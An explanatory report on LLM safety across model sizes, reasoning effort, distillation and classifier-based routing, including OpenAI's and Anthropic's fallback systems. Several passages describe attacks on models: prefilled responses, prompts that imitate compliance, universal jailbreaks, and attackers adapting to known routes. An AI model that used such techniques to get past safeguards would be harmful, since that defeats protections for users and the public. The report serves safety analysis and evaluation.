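Open models make it easier to study how size affects safety, because researchers can run them without a provider's filters. Li and colleagues tested 32 of them, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five collections of harmful prompts. They found no general relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama models were more vulnerable. These comparisons use the attack that worked best on each model, so they measure the worst case rather than everyday use.

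Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, found the opposite trend among the smallest Qwen3 models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 68.4% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 52.7% for the 1.7-billion model and 38.2% for the 4-billion model. Both findings could be right. A very small model may often fail to recognise a harmful request. Above a few billion parameters, most models can probably recognise one, and differences in training may then matter more than size.

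The effect of size can also depend on thinking effort. Li and colleagues ran hybrid models with reasoning (slow thinking) and without it (fast thinking). They used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes many rewritten to get past refusals. For slow thinking, they counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. This table separates the two measures:

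| Model | Fast thinking | Slow thinking, final answer only | Slow thinking, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Qwen3-32B was slightly safer than Qwen3-8B without reasoning but less safe with it. Reasoning made all three Qwen3 models less safe and GLM-4.5-Air safer. Much of the apparent harm comes from the reasoning text, where a model may work through a dangerous plan before refusing. If a product hides that text, the middle column is the relevant one, and the average increase in unsafe output shrinks from 7 points to 1.5. But reasoning still nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's share of unsafe final answers.

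Li and colleagues found a similar split between families on the rewritten prompts in two of the collections. Reasoning made gpt-oss, GLM-4.5-Air and ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS more resistant to these prompts, but made Qwen3 and Huawei's own openPangu more vulnerable.

Reasoning did help consistently when the attacker wrote the beginning of the response. Under the strongest such attack, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe responses on one collection when it reasoned first, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe when the attack made it go straight to its final answer. Li and colleagues think that reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider and recover after a bad start. It is less clear why reasoning makes Qwen3 worse on ordinary harmful requests.

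These results make it hard to treat effort as a safety setting. A router that lowers effort to save money might make one family in its pool safer and another less safe. Published scores also apply only to the effort level tested, and OpenAI ran its honeypot test at the highest level.

### What distillation does to refusals

A distilled model may lose some of its ability to refuse even when its training data contains nothing harmful. DeepSeek, for example, trained existing Llama and Qwen models on reasoning written by its much larger R1. Li and colleagues attacked these distilled models by adding a sentence to the user's prompt that imitated a model planning to comply. On one set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after. Li and colleagues blame a training mix that rewarded reasoning and gave too little weight to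 safety.

A stronger version of this attack worked on 16.1% of SORRY-Bench requests for the original Qwen3-8B, but on only 9.0% for a version distilled from R1. When the attacker wrote the beginning of the response instead, the success rates were nearly the same, at 36.5% for the original and 37.3% for the distilled version.

The format of the training text may matter as much as its content. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, an arrangement known as a chat template. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models from larger ones in the same families, using a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. They did this once with the chat template and once with plain text, and then tested every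 model in the normal chat format. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each model complied:

| Student model | Test | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
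| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Chat-format training did more damage in all six comparisons, though the amount varied from under 4 points to over 32. Budathoki and colleagues examined the pattern of activity inside the models that goes with refusing. After chat-format training, this pattern had shifted further from the original, and the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones less well. A plausible explanation is that the training data contained thousands of examples in which the chat markers led straight to a helpful answer and none in which they led to a refusal.

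The paper attributes the damage mainly to the student's format, but its follow-up test supports this only weakly. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher used it, and 51.4% when both did. Distillation may not be necessary for this large rise, because ordinary training on the same instructions in chat format, with no teacher, brought Gemma's compliance to 53.2%.

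Plain-text training improved the Gemma student's answers much less than chat-format training did. On a measure of how closely its answers matched reference answers, the student scored 22.4 before training, 23.6 after plain-text training and 30.2 after chat-format training. A company that chose plain-text training to keep the refusals would therefore lose most of the benefit of the training.

### When the training data consists of refusals

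Training a small model on a larger one's refusals can make the small model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small models on its responses. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages that the training had not covered. o1-mini itself gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts.

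| Student model | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Repeated training runs with different seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen3, but the increase for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen3 did worst in languages with little training data, with unsafe responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese rising from 8.0% to 14.1%. All three models also got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 points.

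Zhang and colleagues propose several causes. About a third of o1-mini's responses were "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A small model may learn from these to discuss such subjects without learning to be careful. The student may also have magnified the teacher's occasional failures, and narrow training may have overwritten some of its earlier safety training. They tested only the first explanation directly. When they removed the boundary cases, the damage to safety shrank, and the distilled model sometimes became safer than the original, but the losses in mathematics remained.

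### Keeping refusals in a small model

Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe method trains a small model on safety examples that the model writes itself. It assumes that a model that complies with a harmful request can often still recognise the harm when prompted to. The method adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then reasons about the request and usually declines. A safety classifier discards any response it labels unsafe, and the model trains on the remaining ones without the added instruction. The training set also includes the model's ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

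Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring a model's own text. Suppose the classifier accepts a share α of the model's responses to some prompt. Training towards any set of accepted responses moves the model away from its original behaviour by this amount, using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

distance = −log α + extra distance

The unavoidable distance is only 0.05 on a harmless prompt with 95% of responses accepted, but 1.6 on a harmful prompt with 20% accepted. The extra distance is zero only if the accepted responses keep the proportions in which the model itself would have written them. A teacher writes differently, so its responses usually add some. ThinkSafe also adds some on harmful prompts, because its added instruction makes acceptable responses more common but changes their proportions. Using ThinkSafe keeps the model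 closer to the original than using a teacher would only if that change is small enough.

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with training on refusals without reasoning, and with STAR-1, which uses a larger teacher model's reasoning about safety. The last column shows the average score on four mathematics and science tests.

| Qwen3 model | Training | Harmful responses (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
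|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | none | 68.4% | 5.2% | 45.0 |
| 0.6 billion | bare refusals | 43.9% | 83.6% | 40.6 |
| 0.6 billion | STAR-1 | 56.6% | 22.4% | 41.7 |
| 0.6 billion | ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 6.4% | 44.0 |
| 1.7 billion | none | 52.7% | 1.2% | 64.9 |
| 1.7 billion | bare refusals | 38.5% | 61.6% | 64.0 |
| 1.7 billion | STAR-1 | 37.4% | 10.8% | 65.0 |
| 1.7 billion | ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 2.0% | 64.4 |

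Bare refusals improved both models' safety scores, but the smaller one then refused more than four in five harmless requests. ThinkSafe reduced harmful responses further and barely increased wrongful refusals. Lee and colleagues also report large safety gains on DeepSeek's distilled models, so the method may repair some of the damage from distillation.

A small model treated with ThinkSafe can still be less safe than a larger untreated one. After treatment, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 40.4% of HarmBench prompts, slightly more than the 38.2% for the untreated 4-billion-parameter model. The treated 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, at 28.7%.

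## Sending risky requests to a different model as a safeguard

Because models handle risky requests differently, a company can use routing as a safeguard. A safety classifier checks each request, and when it flags one, a different model answers. The user still gets an answer instead of a refusal, so a false alarm does less damage. PrimeGuard, a research method from 2024, similarly sent risky requests to another copy of the same model with stricter instructions.

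The second model may be more careful or less capable. A user who seems suicidal needs a careful reply, so ChatGPT has sent such users' messages to a model that did better on safety tests. Someone who wants to break into a computer network is more dangerous with a very capable assistant, so Anthropic sends requests for this kind of help from its Fable models to a weaker one. The protection then comes partly from the weaker model's limited ability, as well as from its refusals.

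### Rare risks and false alarms

Most of the messages that a classifier flags may be harmless if the risk is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct flags = 90% × 500 = 450
false alarms = 1% × 999,500 = 9,995

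About 4% of the flagged messages would contain real signs. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 31% would. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the second model. A student discussing a sad novel might get a slower or more cautious reply, which is a minor harm. A biology teacher moved to a weaker model might get a worse explanation.

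### ChatGPT and users in distress

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would switch to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

By late September, OpenAI was testing the system on live users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He also said it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder notes is broader than acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying users objected to the unannounced switches and had no way to turn them off.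 They had a point, since someone writing a sad story with GPT-4o could get one paragraph in a different voice without knowing why.

On October 3, OpenAI began sending these messages from users of quick models to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its quick model, and found that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did, while answering sooner. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. On self-harm and suicide, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these scores don't describe ordinary use. But they show that retraining can improve the default model enough to make switching to a reasoning model unnecessary.

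Routing still helped people who had chosen an older model. Clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on mental health and 52% fewer on self-harm. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so the right response was not always clear even to experts.

When OpenAI removed the general router for free and Go users in December 2025, it also removed the distress routing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default, scored better on safety benchmarks. That is a reasonable argument if the benchmarks predict how the model treats real people in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates for risk that emerges gradually, which checking each message on its own could miss.

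### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers. In its announcement, Anthropic named three areas the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, here meaning attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal from Fable.

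Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers worked well. With the fallback turned off, they kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to get around the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

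Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the rate for a particular user could be very different. Fable launched with nearly all biology questions blocked, so a biologist might see a fallback in almost every session, while a novelist might never see one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and useful biology are often hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

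In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag and retrained it. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development. The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes.

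A user can also trigger a fallback without typing anything risky. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages. If the coding assistant from the earlier example opens a page that describes malware while looking for the double-charging bug, the page could trigger a switch from Fable to Opus. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again because the flagged text is still there.

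### The undisclosed limits on AI research

Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard that users could not see. It covered requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. It did not cover biology or cybersecurity, where switching was visible from the start.

According to the original system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this safeguard made Fable less effective instead of switching models. It changed the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small number of its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable about as much as others did, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have received weakened answers.

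Anthropic's reason for the limits was that helping other developers build powerful models faster could be dangerous if their safeguards were weaker. Many researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that the policy would increase the imbalance of power because Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the undisclosed limits "appalling".

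Secrecy also causes practical harm that a visible refusal doesn't. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame the model or the idea being tested. A company that measures Fable's quality to train a router would record the wrong score.

Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. Its developer account, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The account said a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of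 restriction altogether.

### The suspension and the stricter classifier

The day after that revision, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

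Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as what it calls a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only low-risk help. But the margin also sends Opus 4.8 requests that, according to Anthropic, Opus could answer about as well as the original model. Switching models for those requests does little to limit what a user can learn unless the safeguards on Opus block them too.

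### The rules for later models

Anthropic adjusted the safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By October, its stronger Opus models had fallbacks too, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. This table shows which model takes over in Anthropic's own apps:

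| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | none, request blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no switch | no switch | none, request blocked |

Opus 5 can therefore be a fallback for another model and have its own fallback. The rules depend on each model's abilities, so Opus 5.5, which is better at biology than Opus 5, has stricter biology classifiers. Customers can still use either model to search their source code for vulnerabilities, but writing exploits or testing a network by attacking it may trigger a switch to a fallback model.

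Anthropic lets security companies in its Cyber Verification Program use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. The programme did not include Opus 5.5, so the older model may be more useful to these companies.

### When another company builds the product

Anthropic's notices appear in its own apps, but a company that builds a product on Fable decides what its own users see. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, at launch, developers had to include the fallback in every request. A "try again" button that omitted it would return a refusal, even if the rest of the product switched models correctly.

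If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Opus can continue from the unfinished text. In later turns, requests go straight to Opus, and the responses contain no marker of a switch. A program can still check the usage record to find out which model answered, but a user who sees only the text can't tell.

Bricken and colleagues also explain how Anthropic removed most of the usual cost of changing models during a long task. After a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic charged a tenth of the ordinary input price for the conversation so far, as if Opus had already stored it.

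### OpenAI's optional retry

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for GPT-5.6. When a request about cybersecurity or biology needs a closer look, OpenAI's coding tool Codex tells the user that an additional safety check is running. If the response passes, the original model continues; otherwise, the user gets a message that the content can't be shown. Codex may also offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that doesn't go through this check. OpenAI says the retry is optional and that Codex will not silently switch models as part of this check.

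A false alarm therefore delays a Codex user if the check clears the request, whereas a Claude user gets a weaker model. If Codex's check wrongly rejects the request, the Claude user is better off, because Opus will usually still answer. Claude users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to another model.

OpenAI's checks can also depend on an account's history. After an account sends many potentially risky requests, Sol and Terra may temporarily run the check on everything the customer asks, including questions unrelated to biology or security. This could help catch someone who splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces, but it could also slow down a security professional's ordinary work.

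### Whether routing beats one safe model

A company could avoid switching between models by using its safest model for every request. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared this approach with routing on HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests from Stanford University. They used recorded answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Their router predicted how likely each model was to give a harmful answer and picked the one with the lowest risk. They trained it on some categories and tested it on others, because a safety router has to handle kinds of requests it hasn't seen.

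As in the LLMRouterBench comparison, picking the best fixed model after seeing the test results makes the baseline harder to beat. A company has to choose before it knows which requests will arrive, so a fair baseline is the model that was safest on the training categories. This table gives the average share of harmful answers:

| Models in the pool | Fixed model chosen with test results | Fixed model chosen without them | Router |
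|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router always does worse than the baseline chosen with hindsight. Compared with the fair baseline, it reduces harmful answers by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points on average. Bhatti and Vaddina chose a model separately for each test group, so the zero in the last row does not mean that one model was safe on every request. The safest single model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of all 393 requests.

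Even the small gain over the fair baseline came mostly from a slightly better way to choose one fixed model, not from choosing a model for each request. With three or more models available, the router sent every request in a test group to the same model. With two, it used both in only 0.5% of cases.

Routing did better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. In those tests it used several models much more often and beat even the hindsight baseline, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Safety routing may therefore work for kinds of misuse that a company already knows well and add little when people invent new ones.

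The exact figures depend heavily on the choice of judge and on copyright requests. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either of two judge models rated it harmful. With only the GPT judge, the gap between the two baselines in the full pool shrank from 11.3 points to 1.2. The effect of unfamiliar categories met the standard Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance on only three of seven collections of safety tests. On LLMRouterBench, choosing the best fixed model with hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models, so the use of hindsight does not undermine the earlier comparison with that baseline.

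Bhatti and Vaddina also used the AgentDojo benchmark to study agents that encounter malicious instructions while working. A perfect router that had to choose a model before the agent started would have reduced harm by at most two points, because one model was already harmful in only 0.2% of scenarios. They acknowledge that their data contain no natural case of several models with different weaknesses, which is where a safety router should help most.

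Using one safe model for everything has a cost that these harm figures leave out. The model with the least harm among the 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The main model answers 10% of the harmful requests and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. A more careful model answers 2% of the harmful requests and refuses 8.1% of the harmless ones, which is 1.62 times as many. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Apart from the ratio of 1.62, these figures are invented:

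| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Main model for everything | 10 | 495 |
| Careful model for everything | 2 | 802 |
| Careful model for flagged requests, classifier catches 90% of harmful ones | about 3 | 498 |
| The same, classifier catches 40% | about 7 | 498 |

With a good classifier, routing prevents almost as much harm as sending every request to the careful model, and it wrongly refuses about 300 fewer requests. If the classifier misses most of the harmful requests, routing loses much of that protection. The better choice depends on how well the classifier handles unfamiliar requests and how much worse a harmful answer is than a wrongful refusal. If a harmful answer could help someone make a biological weapon, using the careful model for every request might be worth the 300 extra refusals.

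These results apply only indirectly to Fable. Its classifiers only have to detect whether a request is about a restricted subject, which is probably easier than predicting which model will behave badly. HELM Safety also measures whether an answer is harmful, not how much harm a more capable model would add. Anthropic could remove that added harm by offering everyone only Opus 4.8, but users would then lose Fable in the more than 95% of sessions where no classifier was triggered.

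## What can be guaranteed about a system made of several models

Developers usually test the safety of one model at a time, but a customer of a routed product gets whichever model the router picks. To learn how often the whole product fails, a company has to combine the results for its models. Count a harmful answer to a harmful request as a failure. Let *sᵢ* be the share of all harmful requests that reach model *i*, and *fᵢ* the share of those on which the model fails. Then:

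system failure rate = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + … + sₖ × fₖ

Suppose a router splits its traffic evenly between a small model and a large one, but sends 90% of the harmful requests to the small one:

| Model | Share of all requests | Share of harmful requests | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 90% | 10% | 9.0 points |
| Large | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points |

The system fails on 9.1% of harmful requests. Weighting the two failure rates by overall traffic would wrongly give 5.5%. This mistake is easy to make because a gateway's logs show how much traffic each model receives, but nobody has labelled most of those requests as harmful or harmless.

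### Where the harmful requests go

Tests have produced an uneven split like this one. In the experiment with RouteLLM's routers described earlier, only the weak model complied with plainly worded harmful prompts, so each system's failure rate was the share of those prompts that its router sent to the weak model. The rates were 96%, 92% and 52%, while a coin toss would have given about 50%. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 prompts the matrix factorisation router sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the router's training data, so the pattern may have come from that data.

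Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service. One chose between Anthropic models and sent only 10% of the harmful prompts to the stronger one. The other chose between Llama models and sent about 69% to the stronger one, so routers don't always favour the weaker model. They did not report how often these models complied with the prompts, so the failure rates of both systems are unknown.

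The stronger model, GPT-4o, isn't always safe either. It failed on 60% of the prompts when they were phrased more persuasively. Sending it every harmful request would have helped greatly with the plain versions but much less with the persuasive ones.

### Three different promises

A company might promise a low average failure rate, a limit that holds whichever model answers, or the same answer to the same request. Evidence that the system meets one of these promises can be nearly useless for showing that it meets another.

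To guarantee an average failure rate, the company has to test the whole system on a sample of harmful requests that resembles what people actually send. If *n* such requests produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, so 300 requests without a failure support a guarantee of less than about 1%. The guarantee no longer applies if the mix of requests changes. A system can also meet it while failing often on one rare kind of request.

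A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on the mix, but it has to cover every model a request could reach, including fallback models and each effort setting. The same 300 results are weak evidence for such a guarantee. If 270 of the requests went to the small model, only 30 tested the large one, whose failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The worst case can also exceed the failure rate of the worst model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of the same test set, but on different requests. A router that always picked the model that fails would fail on 20%. This is the oracle in reverse, and its upper limit is:

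worst case ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ, with every model tested on the same requests

If the example's rates of 10% and 1% came from the same test set, the worst possible router would produce a rate between 10% and 11%. No company would build that router, but the wording of a request can influence which model receives it, so past traffic doesn't rule out an unfavourable split of requests between the models. A user who can switch models can also try the same request on each one without influencing the router.

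Consistency is harder to promise because even a single model's refusals vary at random. Suppose the small model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time and the large one 90%. Two tries on the same model disagree 18% of the time, by the formula given earlier. If the system picks between the models at random for each try, it refuses half the time, and two tries disagree 50% of the time. A fixed routing rule brings this back to 18%, but only if everything else that affects the choice of model, such as the user's subscription or the earlier conversation, stays the same. Storing and reusing the first answer would remove the disagreement but would also repeat any mistake in that answer.

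### How test results stop applying

Replacing a model with a safer one can make the whole system less safe, because it can change how requests are routed. Suppose a router splits harmful requests evenly between the two models in the example, so the system fails on 5.5% of them. The company then replaces the small model with one that fails on 8%. Because the new model is also better at ordinary work, the router sends it 90% of the harmful requests, and the system's failure rate rises to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 1% = 7.3%.

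Providers can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 system card that its scores for older models come from recent versions and may differ from those published at launch. A company that uses launch scores in its own calculation may be describing models that are no longer running.

Most tests leave out handovers in the middle of a conversation, where the new model has to continue from text that another model wrote. One test in the system card comes close. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI forecast about as many policy violations as with GPT-5.5. The forecast rate rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies for sexual content and fell from 0.03% to 0.02% for bad replies on mental health. OpenAI designed the test to predict ordinary use, but the results are also reassuring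 about handovers to Sol. The test did not include Terra or Luna, and a router that saves money will often hand conversations to a smaller model.

An outage can break a worst-case guarantee while barely changing the long-run average. Suppose a router sends 90% of harmful requests to the large model, for a failure rate of 1.9%. When the large model is down, all requests go to the small model and the failure rate rises to 10%. If the large model is down 1% of the time, the long-run average is still only about 2.0%. But a guarantee that the rate never exceeds 2% would be false throughout the outage, and a monthly report might not show it.

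Safeguards can also differ between tiers. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not Luna, that watch the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has judged it. These classifiers have to be trained for each model because the patterns differ. A two-stage monitor covers all three models. A fast classifier flags text about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. On a set of difficult cases, this monitor caught 94.8% of the risky biology material and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity material.

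OpenAI gives one figure per subject for all three models. Sol and Terra have additional first-stage classifiers that Luna lacks, so Luna's rate could be lower. Luna may also need less protection because it is the least capable of the three, but OpenAI still treats it as highly capable in both subjects. A worst-case guarantee for the whole family would require separate results for Luna.

### What a company can do about it

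The most direct remedy is a minimum standard for every model in the pool. If the company wants a failure rate of at most 2%, the small model in the example has to improve or leave. Leaving would remove most of the savings, and very strict models also tend to refuse harmless requests, as Bhatti and Vaddina found. A cheaper alternative is to keep the small model and limit the share *s* of harmful requests that it receives:

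s × 10% + (1 − s) × 1% ≤ 2%, so s ≤ 11%

This gives only an average guarantee, and it requires the system to recognise at least eight in nine harmful requests before choosing a model.

Another remedy is to put one safety classifier around the whole system. In the arrangement that *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes, this guard model checks every answer and replaces unsafe ones with a standard refusal. If the guard misses a share *mᵢ* of the harmful answers from model *i*, each term in the formula gets another factor:

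system failure rate = s₁ × f₁ × m₁ + … + sₖ × fₖ × mₖ

A guard that misses 20% of harmful answers from either model cuts the rate of harmful answers from 9.1% to 1.8%. If it misses half of the small model's harmful answers, perhaps because its developer trained it mostly on answers from the large model, the rate falls only to 4.5%. The guard therefore needs testing on answers from every model. It also adds a full pass through a second model, which *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* calls infeasible where computing resources are tight. This may rule out a guard for a model running on a phone.

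Another weakness of a shared guard is that anything that gets past it does so for every model. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had more access than a real attacker would, including to the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

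Companies should also test the system as it runs, with the router and the safeguards switched on. In OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak found with blocking turned off. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes none. The first figure is therefore a poor guide to what a customer could do with the product. Each model still needs separate testing, because rarely used routes get few requests when the whole system is tested. Fallback models need particular care. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated from recorded runs that the same attack could raise or lower total harm depending on which model took over.

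Pinning means asking the provider for a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. It keeps *fᵢ* from changing unexpectedly, as long as the company also pins its router and thresholds. But the provider's safeguards are outside the model and can change even when the version is pinned. Such changes are often desirable, as when OpenAI kept changing GPT-5.6's safeguards as testers broke them. A pinned version may also miss later improvements to the model's safety training, and the company has to repeat its tests when the provider retires that version.

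Finally, a company can record which model answered each request, with the version, the effort setting, the router's choice and any classifier decision. A record prevents nothing by itself, but without one the company can't estimate *sᵢ* or find out which model gave a customer dangerous advice. Records take up storage and can contain private information. Publishing the full route can also help attackers, who can adapt to a known model. In one of Bhatti and Vaddina's tests, such an attacker lowered GPT-5.4's rate of recognising planted instructions by 19.6 percentage points. The company therefore has reason to be careful about publishing every detail, but it can still tell users when a different model has replaced the one they chose.

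### What European rules and safety cases require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. Its safety chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", although developers should consider the surrounding system as far as they can foresee it. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so it does not cover a business that builds a router on models it buys from others.

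The chapter has no separate rules for routers, but several of its general rules affect them. Developers must monitor their models inside their own products. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe how versions of a model differ in risks and safeguards, and one report may cover several models if none of them makes sense alone. Other relevant rules appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text:

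- Tests must match the expected use of the model, including the software and tools around it.
- A developer must update its report if the model's place in AI systems changes so much that the original safety argument no longer holds.
- A report on a serious incident must name the model involved and the chain of events.
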